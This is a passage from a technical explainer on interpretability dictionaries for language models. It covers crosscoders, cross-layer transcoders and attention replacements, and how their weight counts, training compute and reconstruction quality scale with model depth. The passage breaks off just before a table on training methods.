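### Finding a feature at one depth

Each latent in the usual weakly causal crosscoder is also restricted to reading only one layer. This made no difference for "bank", where each vector appears at full strength in a single step, but it matters when several layers build up a feature.

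In another invented example, the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 both add to the same direction and together always bring the feature to strength 1 by layer 3. If MLP 2 always supplies half, one latent that reads layer 2 is enough to represent the feature. Its activation is 0.5, and decoder lengths of 1, 2 and 2 give the correct strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1 in layers 2, 3 and 4.

Now suppose MLP 2 supplies 0.5 in half of the sentences and only 0.2 in the other half, with MLP 3 making up the difference. The latent reading layer 2 can no longer predict the later layers accurately. The decoder length with the smallest squared error is about 2.41, which gives estimates of 1.21 and 0.48 when the true strength is 1 in both cases. A latent reading layer 3 would get layers 3 and 4 exactly right but couldn't write to layer 2. The dictionary therefore either has this error or needs two latents for one feature,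 one for its partial form in layer 2 and one for its complete form in layers 3 and 4.

An acausal latent would do better. It could read the finished feature in layer 3, write the right amount to layers 3 and 4, and write 0.35 to layer 2, which would be 0.15 too high or too low. It can't match layer 2 exactly because a latent has only one activation per token and its decoder lengths are fixed, so the amounts it writes to different layers are in the same ratio on every token.

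Reading early also makes a feature harder to detect reliably. The feature is weaker when only some of the layers that write it have done so, so interference from other features in superposition can more easily hide or imitate it. A latent that reads several layers can combine evidence from them, which helps to the extent that the interference differs between layers.

If a latent reads only one layer, something has to determine which layer that is. McDougall and colleagues built their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer SAEs they had already trained. Joining these directly produced redundant latents, because SAEs at different layers had learned much the same concepts. They therefore selected latents from the earliest layer upward, and each time they chose one, they excluded the most similar latent in each later SAE, comparing the early latent's decoder vector with the later one's encoder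 vector. This gives a persistent feature a single latent, which reads near the layer where the feature first appears and can write to all the later layers. If a feature builds up slowly, however, the method favors reading it at the depth where it is hardest to detect.

It is hard to say how much real crosscoders lose by reading only one layer. If ordinary acausal latents depend on about two layers on average, many of them might lose little. But in Demou and colleagues' modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the latents that depended on many layers were more interesting. For example, a latent for verbs of advocacy, such as "lobbying" and "pleaded", had a functional coherence of 7.1 out of 8, compared with 1.0 for a latent for digits.

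Those latents come from the extremes of the range, in a dictionary trained with random masking. Random masking favors latents that use several layers, even when any one of those layers would be enough. A latent that depends on seven layers may be reading the same information from all seven. If so, a latent that reads only one layer could find the feature just as well.

### Stored content and computation

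A CLT reconstructs MLP outputs, not the stream. In the original "bank" example, the MLPs add nothing at this token, so the CLT needs no latents, although the stream contains $b$ at every layer and $r$ or $f$ from layer 3 on. Even if MLP 1 had produced $b$, the two senses would need no latent, because they reach the token through attention.

Suppose next that MLP 4 does respond to a river bank, by adding a vector $w$ that makes words about water more likely to follow. The CLT now needs a latent that reads the stream before MLP 4, becomes active when $b$ and $r$ are both present, and writes $w$. That latent's encoder weights show that the MLP's output depends on the river sense. A residual-stream crosscoder needs no new latent, because its "river bank" latent can write $b + r + w$ to layer 4. This shows that $w$ accompanies the river sense, but not whether attention or an MLP added $w$, or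 which earlier vector $w$ depends on.

A CLT is therefore a poor guide to what the residual stream contains. The latents that read layer 4 can't show whether the model still represents "bank" there. To find out, one would have to add up everything that earlier parts of the model contributed, including the token's original vector and the attention outputs, neither of which has CLT latents.

Lindsey and colleagues' hybrid reads the stream before an MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output, which allows a direct comparison of stored and computed content. They measured how each latent's decoder length was divided between the two targets. The latents fell into three clear groups, writing only to the incoming stream, only to the MLP's output, or to both. They regarded the output-only latents as newly computed features. One was active on words that indicate uniqueness, such as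 "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents that each responded to particular words of this kind. They often saw specific instances feed a more general concept in this way, but describe the pattern as anecdotal.

Among the latents that wrote to both targets more evenly, the directions before and after the MLP were only weakly related. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs relay many features along a different direction without changing them nonlinearly. A CLT has to account for this relay because it is part of the MLP's output, even though it adds no new concept. Some CLT latents may therefore describe the model moving a feature rather than computing one. McDougall and colleagues add skip connections to some of their transcoders, which are meant to handle the relay instead.

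CLTs also read at one depth, but this limits them less when several MLPs build a feature. A latent that reads before MLP 2 can write to the outputs of MLPs 2 and 3, each in its own proportion. It can therefore represent a feature in cross-layer superposition, provided that MLP 3's share depends only on information available before MLP 2. However, writing to later MLPs can hide steps that the model really performs. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* argues that the sparsity penalty encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers.

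### What attention computes

A CLT does not need a latent for $r$ because it uses the original model's attention. If it also had to predict attention's output, it would make an error that adding latents could not remove. Just before attention runs in layer 3, the stream at "bank" is $b$ in both sentences. A latent that reads only this token has the same activation in both, so the dictionary must make the same prediction for two different outputs, $r$ and $f$. The information that distinguishes them is at another token, such as "river" or "loan". If the sentences are equally common, the best prediction is the average, $(r+f)/2$, which leaves a squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for predicting nothing.

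Researchers have since tried all three of the remedies that Lindsey and colleagues proposed.

#### Treating attention as linear

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which decides how strongly every token draws on the tokens up to and including it. For one head, the output at token $p$ is

$$o_p = \sum_{s \le p} A_{p,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the stream at token $s$ (after normalisation), $A_{p,s}$ is the attention weight from $p$ to $s$, and $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. The weights $A_{p,s}$ depend on the stream in a nonlinear way. If one fixes them at the values the model produced on a given prompt, the output becomes linear in $x_s$, and the vector $r$ at "bank" can be traced back to the token "river".

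Ameisen and colleagues use this approach and acknowledge that it accounts for the information that moved between tokens but not for why the model moved it. In the "bank" example, it would show that $r$ came from "river" without explaining why the head attended to "river" rather than another word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, report that this omission made the resulting graphs useless for many prompts. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the model answers by attending to the right option, so explaining the answer requires explaining why the model attended there.

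Their solution starts from the score that a head computes for each pair of tokens before it converts scores into weights. In a standard attention layer, the score between tokens $p$ and $s$ is $x_p^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s$. If a dictionary expresses the stream at each token as a sum of decoder vectors $d_i$ with activations $z_i$, the score splits into one term for each pair of latents:

$$x_p^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s \approx \sum_{i,j} z_i(p)\, z_j(s)\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$$

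A full account also has terms for biases and reconstruction error. A large term for "bank" at one token and "river" at the other would explain why the head connected them.

Kamath and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads responsible attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then suppressed the latents for names of aunts and uncles at the token "Sally", but only within those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts, which is good evidence that the latents mattered for this prompt. The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which depend on how all the tokens' scores compare, so a researcher has to check by hand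 why a head did not attend to the alternatives.

#### Weakly causal latents for attention outputs

The second remedy gives attention outputs their own latents, which read those outputs directly. These latents have to be weakly causal because the preceding stream at one token can't fully predict the attention outputs, as the average of $r$ and $f$ illustrates. In the example, one latent would read $r$ in layer 3's attention output and reconstruct it there. This would show at which layer and token the sense arrived, but the latent would copy the result of attention without explaining it.

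In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first combined CLTs with ordinary SAEs on attention outputs. They found this moderately useful, but less than they had expected, because the new latents often resembled the CLT's or were easy to guess from them. A version with attention latents that were weakly causal across layers gave a better tradeoff between error and sparsity and somewhat simpler graphs. They took this as some evidence that features in attention outputs span layers.

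In a related experiment, Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors (the information that heads can pass on to other tokens) of layers 4 and 10 together, and compared it with a separate SAE for each layer. At the same normalised error, the joint SAE used about half as many active latents. They consider this significant evidence of cross-layer representations in attention. It is weaker evidence that the two layers build features jointly. The number would also halve if both layers merely read the same persistent features from the residual stream, because the joint SAE would use one latent for each feature where the separate SAEs use two.

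#### Replacing the attention layer

Jermyn and colleagues also tried the third remedy, training a layer with many simple heads to imitate an original attention layer. They hoped each head would perform one recognisable operation. Some did, but the results were always somewhat messy, and the team couldn't resolve the training difficulties. They thought the approach could probably be made to work, though not easily.

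Jermyn and colleagues had more success with multitoken transcoders, which aren't restricted to a single token. Each latent becomes active at a source token, an attention pattern carries its activation to other tokens, and its decoder writes there. For example, a latent could become active at "river" and write $r$ at "bank". Each latent's pattern is a learned combination of the patterns of the model's heads. When the researchers allowed each latent only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active latents for the same error, which suggests that the model spreads single attention features over several heads. Because multitoken transcoders take their patterns from the model, they can show what moves and where it goes, but not how the model forms the patterns.

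Kamath and colleagues found that when multitoken transcoders or SAEs on attention outputs replace many layers at once, their errors accumulate in the residual stream until unexplained error dominates the analysis. They therefore used a separate SAE on the residual stream of every layer, accepting that this made connections through MLPs nonlinear.

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) learns its own attention patterns instead of reusing the original model's. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes it as a layer with far more heads than the original, only a few of which are active on each token. Each head writes along a single direction, much like an SAE latent, and groups of heads share the weights that determine where they attend. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has combined Lorsa with MLP transcoders in what it calls Complete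 Replacement Models. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users of the platform can generate circuit graphs this way for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with separate nodes for the attention heads and the transcoder latents.

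## How do parameter count and training cost grow with depth?

A latent needs one weight vector for every layer it reads and another for every layer it writes, each with the dimension of the residual stream. The number of weights in a dictionary is therefore the number of latents times the average number of vectors per latent times that dimension. In a 16-layer model, an SAE latent has 2 vectors, a latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has 9.5 on average, and an acausal crosscoder latent has 32.

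### Counting the weights

Suppose a model has $L$ layers and a $d$-dimensional residual stream, and a dictionary has $m$ latents for each layer. An encoder matrix from one layer to one group of $m$ latents has $md$ weights, and so does a decoder matrix from one group to one layer, so we can compare the designs by counting matrices. The counts below ignore biases, which add only one number per latent and one vector per layer.

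A set of per-layer SAEs or transcoders has one encoder and one decoder for each layer, so $2L$ matrices.

The usual weakly causal crosscoder also has $L$ encoders, because each group of latents reads one layer. Group $k$ writes layer $k$ and everything after it, which takes $L-k+1$ decoders. The total is

$$L + \sum_{k=1}^{L}(L-k+1) \;=\; L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2} \;=\; \frac{L(L+3)}{2}$$

A CLT has the same count because group $k$ still writes to layer $k$ and all later layers, although it writes to MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. *decode clt*, an open-source Python package for training CLTs, gives GPT-2 small as an example. The model has 12 layers, so its CLT has 12 encoders and $12 \times 13/2 = 78$ decoders.

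A strictly causal crosscoder on the residual stream is slightly smaller. Its latents write only to the layers after the one they read, so no latents read the last layer. This leaves $L-1$ encoders and $L(L-1)/2$ decoders.

Suppose an acausal crosscoder again has $mL$ latents in total. Each latent has $L$ encoder vectors and $L$ decoder vectors, so the weights make up $2L^2$ matrices of $m$ vectors each.

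| Design | Encoders | Decoders | Total weights | Matrices for $L=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAEs or transcoders | $L$ | $L$ | $2mdL$ | 8 |
| Strictly causal, residual stream only | $L-1$ | $L(L-1)/2$ | $md(L-1)(L+2)/2$ | 9 |
| Weakly causal (one layer read), or CLT | $L$ | $L(L+1)/2$ | $mdL(L+3)/2$ | 14 |
| Acausal, $mL$ latents in total | $L^2$ | $L^2$ | $2mdL^2$ | 32 |

A weakly causal crosscoder is larger if its latents read more than one layer. If group $k$ reads every layer up to $k$, it needs $k$ encoders and $L-k+1$ decoders. That is $L+1$ matrices per group and $L(L+1)$ in total, nearly twice the count for latents that read one layer.

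Windows limit growth more strongly. A "convolutional" crosscoder with $m$ latents for each window of $K$ layers has $L-K+1$ windows and $2K$ matrices per window, so its size grows linearly with depth for a fixed $K$.

### A worked example

Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. With 65,536 latents per layer, each matrix has $65{,}536 \times 2{,}048$ weights, or about 134 million. The last column below shows a model with the same width and number of latents per layer but twice the depth.

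| Design | Weights, 16 layers | Weights, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 4.3 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Strictly causal, residual stream only | 18.1 billion | 70.7 billion |
| Weakly causal, or CLT | 20.4 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Acausal, equally many latents | 68.7 billion | 274.9 billion |

Even at 16 layers, the CLT has more than 15 times as many weights as the language model. Doubling the depth to 32 layers multiplies the CLT's size by $560/152$, or about 3.7. The factor is less than 4 because $L(L+3)/2$ contains a linear term as well as a quadratic one, but it approaches 4 as models get deeper.

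Larger models usually have wider residual streams as well as more layers. If the number of latents per layer is a fixed multiple of $d$, the size of each matrix grows with $d^2$. The CLT in *Cross-Layer TopK* covers Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and uses 32,768 latents per layer. The residual stream is twice as wide as in the Llama example, but each layer has half as many latents, so each matrix again has about 134 million weights. With 36 layers, the CLT has 702 matrices and about 94 billion weights in total.

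### Fixing the total number of latents

The quadratic growth comes from holding the number of latents per layer constant, so a deeper model has more latents, each with more vectors. With a fixed total of $M$ latents, per-layer SAEs need $2Md$ weights at any depth. The count grows only linearly with depth for a CLT, which needs $Md(L+3)/2$ weights if it divides its latents equally between layers, and for an acausal crosscoder, which needs $2MdL$.

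A fixed total number of latents is a natural choice for an acausal crosscoder, because its latents belong to no particular layer and one latent can follow a persistent feature through the whole model. With 65,536 latents, an acausal crosscoder for Llama-3.2-1B has 4.3 billion weights, the same number as 16 transcoders with 65,536 latents each. With as many weights as the CLT, it can have about 311,000 latents, compared with just over a million in the CLT.

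Whether the total can stay fixed depends on what the additional layers do. If they mostly pass on existing features, a crosscoder needs few new latents to cover them. If each layer computes many new features, the number of latents has to rise with depth, and the growth becomes quadratic again.

### Does a CLT latent write to its own layer?

Draye and colleagues give a different count for a CLT on the same Llama model, 27.4 billion weights, mostly because their calculation assumes 98,304 latents per layer, although the CLT they trained has 65,536. They also count decoders only from earlier layers to later ones, which leaves 120 decoders and 16 encoders, or 136 matrices instead of 152. With 65,536 latents per layer, their formula would give 18.3 billion weights.

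Their equation for the reconstruction has the same restriction. It sums over source layers $\ell < \ell'$, so as written, a latent never writes to the MLP of the layer it reads. This is probably a slip in the notation, because MLP 1 would have no latents to predict its output, and the latents that read layer 16 would have nothing to write, although the formula still counts their encoder. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same authors, sums over $\ell \le \ell'$. The definition by Ameisen and colleagues also includes the latent's own layer, and the figure of 20.4 billion is based on that definition.

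### From weights to operations

Dense training uses every weight for every token, including the weights of latents that turn out to be inactive. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, which computes the reconstruction. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, requires about twice as many operations. The usual estimate is therefore six operations per weight per token.

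Ameisen and colleagues' estimates for Google's Gemma 2 models agree well with this rule. For the 2B model, which has 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, they consider a CLT with 2 million latents in total, trained on 1 billion tokens. The formula $Md(L+3)/2$ gives about 67 billion weights, so at six operations per weight per token, training takes $4.0 \times 10^{20}$ operations. They estimate $3.8 \times 10^{20}$, or roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU running at half its peak speed.

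For the 9B model, they consider 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens. The estimate rises to $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 3,844 H100 hours, about 18 times as much. Depth explains only a small part of the increase:

| What increases | Factor |
|---|---|
| Training tokens | 3 |
| Total latents | 2.5 |
| Width of the residual stream | 1.56 |
| Average vectors per latent (26 to 42 layers) | 1.55 |

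Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million total latents on the 18-layer research model, and with 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest runs used about 3 billion and 16 billion tokens, respectively. The research model's CLT has 17 groups of latents. If the groups are equally large, a latent has ten vectors on average, so the 10-million-latent version contains about 100 million vectors.

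Each CLT latent therefore adds far more to the training cost than a per-layer latent does, but a CLT needs fewer latents. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders at equal training cost.

### Skipping inactive latents

Most of this dense computation adds nothing to the reconstruction, because it multiplies decoder vectors by zero. Sparse decoding looks up and sums only the decoder vectors of the active latents.

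Suppose 50 latents per layer are active on a token in the Llama example, or 800 altogether. A latent has 8.5 decoder vectors on average, so the decoder needs about 14 million weights for this token instead of 18.3 billion. The encoder still uses all of its 2.1 billion weights, because it has to compute a value for every latent to determine which are active. The whole forward pass needs about a ninth of the dense computation.

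The remaining computation is almost entirely encoder work, which grows linearly with depth. The sparse decoder's computation still grows quadratically if 50 latents stay active in every layer, but it would not match the encoder's until the model had about 2,600 layers. This is consistent with what McDougall and colleagues report for the multi-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2. They say naive computation grows with the square of the number of layers, but their sparse kernels (GPU routines that skip inactive latents) make the effective computation roughly linear.

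The saving in time is smaller than the saving in operations, because GPUs are much better at large matrix multiplications than at scattered lookups. Draye and colleagues compared the two methods for a stream of 2,048 dimensions. Sparse decoding, which uses lookups, was faster only below about 20 active latents when the dictionary was 8 times as wide as the stream, about 50 when it was 16 times as wide, and about 100, or 0.15% of the dictionary, when it was 32 times as wide.

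Far more latents are active at the start of training than later. CLT-Forge, the library Draye and colleagues describe, therefore monitors L0, the number of active latents, and switches from dense to sparse decoding when L0 falls below the break-even point. In their Llama run, L0 dropped below 100 about a third of the way through and ended at 22.5.

The backward pass could also skip inactive latents, but with JumpReLU this can lose some of the gradient that trains the thresholds. The number of active latents changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so training adjusts the threshold with an approximate gradient, which can be non-zero even for inactive latents. Ameisen and colleagues think losing this gradient may not matter, but they had not tried skipping these latents, and they trained their own CLTs without sparse kernels.

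### Dividing the dictionary between GPUs

Sparse decoding doesn't reduce the number of weights a GPU has to store, because any latent may become active on the next token. The Llama CLT's 20.4 billion weights take 41 GB at two bytes each. Adam, the standard training algorithm, also needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight. Even if each of these also takes only two bytes, the total is 163 GB, about twice the memory of an 80 GB H100.

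CLT-Forge divides the latents between GPUs, as Ameisen and colleagues do. The simplest method, data parallelism, would give each GPU a full copy of the dictionary and different tokens to process, but a full copy doesn't fit on one GPU. With eight GPUs, each stores 8,192 of every layer's 65,536 latents, along with their encoder and decoder vectors. All eight process the same tokens, compute their own latents' contributions to the reconstruction, and then sum them.

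Because of this final sum, the amount of data that GPUs must exchange grows with depth. For every token, each GPU must share an estimate for all 16 MLP outputs, which is $16 \times 2{,}048$, or 32,768 numbers, while a GPU working on a single layer's transcoder shares only 2,048. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that if GPUs use the same amount of memory for weights, a CLT and per-layer transcoders require the same number of operations per GPU, but the CLT needs $L$ times as much network bandwidth. They advise anyone training CLTs to spend more time optimising network communication than they would for transcoders.

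They also describe, but did not implement, a way to avoid the sum. The GPUs would still divide the encoder by latents, but would divide the decoder by output dimensions. Each GPU would then predict its own slice of every MLP output in full, using the positions and activation values of all active latents across the GPUs. With 800 active latents, that is 800 positions and 800 values, far fewer than 32,768 numbers. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports that sparse decoding reduced both computation and communication in its set-up, making each training step 2.9 times as fast.

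Draye and colleagues trained the Llama CLT on 307 million tokens in 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or about 140 GPU hours. At six operations per weight per token, even fully dense training would take about 21 GPU hours at half of peak speed. The remaining time presumably went on moving data and operations that run well below that speed.

A second run supports the same conclusion. Their CLT for GPT-2 has about 1.7 billion weights, a twelfth as many as in the first run, and they trained it on 209 million tokens. Although the dense calculation is nearly 18 times smaller, training still took 5 hours on the same hardware, partly because this run used slower 32-bit numbers. For CLTs of this size, then, the number of weights predicts the memory requirement much better than it predicts training time.

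### Loading and storing activations

A researcher can train SAEs one layer at a time, loading only that layer's activations. Training a crosscoder or CLT requires loading each token's activations from every covered layer at once. Running the language model takes the same computation whether one saves activations from one layer or all $L$ layers, but saving all of them means moving $L$ times as much data.

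The training program can run the language model alongside the dictionary and discard each batch of activations after use, which needs no disk space. Alternatively, it can save the activations once and read them back, which is faster if several training runs reuse them, for example while a researcher tries different sparsity settings. Draye and colleagues found that reading saved activations gave the highest loading speed but required an initial pass to create the files.

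Storing one vector of 2,048 two-byte numbers for each of Llama's 16 layers takes about 65 kilobytes per token, or nearly 20 TB for 300 million tokens. Draye and colleagues give the same figure for their uncompressed cache. Storing separate MLP inputs and outputs at this precision would double the size.

CLT-Forge can round each number to eight bits and then compress the files, which Draye and colleagues say reduced the cache to around 4 TB. Their largest reported compression factor, 3.6, would leave about 5.5 TB, so the 4 TB figure must be approximate. The rounding introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%, before any error from the dictionary. Draye and colleagues still obtained a CLT that explains about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs, but they don't compare it with a CLT trained on unrounded activations.

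### Sharing decoder weights

Since most of a CLT's weights are in its decoders, some proposals share decoder weights. *decode clt* has an option that gives each group a single decoder for all the layers it writes. A CLT then has $L$ encoders and $L$ decoders, the same $2mdL$ weights as per-layer transcoders. But each latent has to add the same vector to every MLP output from its own layer onward, even where the model uses a different direction or adds nothing.

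Ameisen and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a less restrictive version. Each latent would have one decoder vector, and a learned linear map for each pair of layers would translate the vectors of all latents in a group. A map has $d^2$ weights, compared with $md$ for a separate decoder. For Llama-3.2-1B, the 120 maps would add about 0.5 billion weights to the 4.3 billion for the encoders and single decoders, for a total of 4.8 billion instead of 20.4 billion with separate decoders. The latents could then change direction with depth, but all those in a group would have to change in the same way.

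### Starting from single-layer models

McDougall and colleagues reduced training time by building their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, which take less compute to train and are easier to train in parallel. They chose which latents to take from each layer using the method for avoiding duplicates described earlier. Matryoshka training makes this choice easier because it orders an SAE's latents so that the first ones give a usable reconstruction by themselves. They could therefore take the first part of each SAE's list of latents.

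The selected latents have a higher combined L0 than a multi-layer dictionary should have. Forcing L0 down immediately could destabilise training, so the target started high, based on the summed L0 of the selected latents, and then fell over 50,000 steps.

In one crosscoder, the decoder vectors changed during training but stayed fairly similar to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations to what the crosscoder needs. It could also mean that training stayed near its starting point and missed better solutions further away. Comparing this crosscoder with one trained from random weights to the same loss would help separate these explanations.

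Single-layer models also have direct counterparts for only $2L$ of the $L(L+3)/2$ matrices, since they contain no decoders from one layer to another. That is 8 of 14 matrices in a four-layer crosscoder and 52 of 377 in a CLT for a 26-layer model, so much more of the CLT is left to learn in training.

### What Google could afford to release

These costs help explain why McDougall and colleagues limited their crosscoders to four layers and their CLTs to the two smallest Gemma 3 models. The last column below gives the number of matrices a weakly causal crosscoder or CLT needs to cover the whole model. Covering four layers takes 14.

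| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Layers in the crosscoder | CLT released | Matrices for full depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 5, 9, 12, 15 | yes | 189 |
| 1B | 26 | 7, 13, 17, 22 | yes | 377 |
| 4B | 34 | 9, 17, 22, 29 | no | 629 |
| 12B | 48 | 12, 24, 31, 41 | no | 1,224 |
| 27B | 62 | 16, 31, 40, 53 | no | 2,015 |

A crosscoder on all 62 layers of the largest model would have 144 times as many weights as the four-layer version if both had the same number of latents per layer, and about nine times as many if both had the same total number of latents.

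The crosscoders come in four widths, from about 64,000 to 1 million latents, and the CLTs in two, about 256,000 and 512,000. Both come with target L0 values of 50 and 150, and the CLTs also come with and without skip connections. A skip connection adds only one $d \times d$ matrix per layer, which is negligible compared with the decoders. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a second version of every dictionary for the chat model of the same size. They list a folder of CLTs on the model card for the 4B chat model, but state on the same card that CLTs exist only for the 270M and 1B models.

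## How well does each design reconstruct activations for a given size and budget?

An acausal latent takes far more compute to train than an SAE latent, so it has to contribute far more to the reconstruction to be worth using. The most direct test so far is a preliminary experiment in the October 2024 note, on a single 18-layer model.

### Acausal crosscoders against SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. They kept the weight of the sparsity penalty (the L1 coefficient, $\lambda$) fixed across runs and varied the number of latents and training steps to find the best dictionary size for each compute budget. They compared the designs mainly by evaluation loss, which is the sum of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty over all layers.

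With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. With the same training compute, the SAEs did better, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to match them. Lindsey and colleagues also compared reconstruction error against L0 for the whole model, summing L0 across the 18 SAEs, and the crosscoder did much better.

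These results are consistent because each comparison counts something different. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in every layer where it is present, and both kinds of dictionary represent it perfectly. The table shows what each needs, with the SAEs' number first and the crosscoder's second.

| Layers with the feature | Latents | Weight vectors | Active latents | Sum of decoder lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
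| 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 36 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 9 | 9 / 1 | 18 / 36 | 9 / 1 | 9 / 9 |
| 18 | 18 / 1 | 36 / 36 | 18 / 1 | 18 / 18 |

A feature present in nine layers reproduces all three results. The crosscoder needs a ninth as many latents, both in total and active, but twice as many weights, so training takes about twice as much compute. The penalty is the same for both dictionaries because it sums decoder lengths over layers. The evaluation loss therefore measures how well a few latents describe each layer, while whole-model L0 measures how concisely they describe all the layers together.

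The table shows why an acausal crosscoder has trouble winning on compute: even a feature present in all 18 layers only breaks even. To do better, the crosscoder would need some other advantage, such as combining evidence from several layers when it computes a latent's activation. The twofold compute gap doesn't mean that real features span nine layers on average, because real latents are imperfect and the best runs may have differed in length.

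The comparison at equal numbers of latents favors the crosscoder, because it then has 18 times as many weights as the SAEs. Still, the extra weights would help little if the layers' contents were unrelated, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the layers contain a significant amount of redundant, linearly correlated structure.

A lower evaluation loss can come from a smaller penalty rather than a more accurate reconstruction. The comparison with whole-model L0 avoids this problem, but it may understate what a crosscoder can do, because Lindsey and colleagues took its data points from the runs with the best training loss and penalized the sum of decoder lengths, which isn't the best penalty for this measure. Using a single value of $\lambda$ also leaves open whether the ranking would change at other levels of sparsity. The basic acausal crosscoder also isn't the best version of the design,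 since Demou and colleagues later reduced its reconstruction error by 25–50% with shared low-rank weights and random layer masking.

### Weakly causal crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues also trained the usual weakly causal crosscoder. For a given amount of compute, it did slightly worse than per-layer SAEs and slightly better than the acausal crosscoder. But it needed 3 to 4 times as many latents as the acausal crosscoder to match its performance.

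A weakly causal crosscoder can need many more latents without needing more compute because each latent has fewer weights. In an 18-layer model, an acausal latent has 36 weight vectors, about 3.4 times the weakly causal average of 10.5 if the groups are equally large. Three weakly causal latents have 31.5 vectors, 12.5% fewer than one acausal latent, and four have 42, about 17% more. The note doesn't include this calculation, but the result fits the small difference in compute efficiency that Lindsey and colleagues measured.

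Part of the difference per latent may arise because a weakly causal latent can write only 9.5 of the 18 layers on average, about half as many as an acausal one. The rest may arise because a weakly causal latent reads only one layer.

The near tie on compute may not hold at other depths. An acausal latent takes only 2.3 times as much compute as a weakly causal one when the crosscoder covers four layers, and the ratio approaches 4 in very deep models. The number of extra latents that a weakly causal crosscoder needs probably changes with depth too, but Lindsey and colleagues report it only for this model.

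#### What sparse kernels would change

All these compute figures assume dense training. Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that sparse kernels, which skip inactive latents, would help causal crosscoders most because most of their weights are in the decoder. They thought this might make weakly causal crosscoders more compute-efficient than per-layer SAEs.

The most that sparse kernels could save is easy to calculate. If decoding became free, only the encoder vectors would still cost anything:

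| Design, 18 layers | Vectors per latent | Encoder vectors only | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAE | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| Weakly causal | 10.5 | 1 | 10.5 times |
| Acausal | 36 | 18 | 2 times |

In this extreme case, a weakly causal latent would use no more compute than an SAE latent, although it could write to many more layers. An acausal latent would still use 18 times as much.

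Actual savings are much smaller. The 36-layer CLT in *Cross-Layer TopK* has an average of 19.5 vectors per latent, only one of them in the encoder, yet sparse decoding made its training steps only 2.9 times as fast. A similar speedup might still put the weakly causal crosscoder ahead of the SAEs, because it was only slightly behind them in the 2024 comparison and sparse kernels could at most halve the SAEs' compute. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of that comparison with sparse kernels.

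### Limiting latents to a window

Restricting each latent to a window of layers also reduces compute. Lindsey and colleagues hoped that their "convolutional" crosscoders would keep most of the benefit of a full crosscoder with a fraction of the compute. If most features spanned only three or four layers, for example, a window of that width would achieve most of the improvement, and a wider one would add compute with little effect.

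The evaluation loss changed fairly linearly as the window widened from one layer to all 18, and no width stood out as a particularly good compromise. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller acausal crosscoder trained with the same compute.

The decoder norm profiles of the full crosscoder suggest a reason. Most latents had decoder norms that peaked in a particular layer. Some norms fell sharply on either side of the peak, but many fell gradually and remained substantial in most or all layers. Because features span such different numbers of layers, each increase in width lets the crosscoder merge a few more duplicates, and the benefit never stops suddenly.

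### Why a CLT needs a different comparison

The 2024 note describes only preliminary experiments with CLTs and does not compare their reconstruction error with that of the other designs. Such a comparison would be misleading anyway, because a CLT predicts MLP outputs, while the other crosscoders in the experiment reconstruct the residual stream.

Researchers often measure error by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the mean. Suppose the residual stream after an MLP has a variance of 10, with 9 from earlier layers and an uncorrelated 1 from the MLP. A dictionary that captures everything except the MLP's contribution has an FVU of 10% on the stream but 100% on the MLP's output. A residual-stream crosscoder can therefore have a low FVU while missing much of the MLP output that a CLT is trained to predict.

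The natural comparison for a CLT is a set of per-layer transcoders, which predict the same outputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 for *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025). The transcoders had 131,072 latents per layer and the CLTs had 32,768, which gave them similar numbers of weights, about 2.4 and 2.3 billion respectively. The CLTs generally had better replacement scores, though not dramatically. The replacement score is the share of influence on the model's output that a traced circuit attributes to latents instead of to reconstruction errors, so it is not a measure of reconstruction error itself.

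### The effect of the training method

Two CLTs of the same size can have quite different reconstruction errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* trained CLTs with 32,768 latents per layer on Qwen3-8B-Base, using different rules for which latents stay active. "Dead" latents in the table are those that did not activate during the last 8.2 million training tokens.

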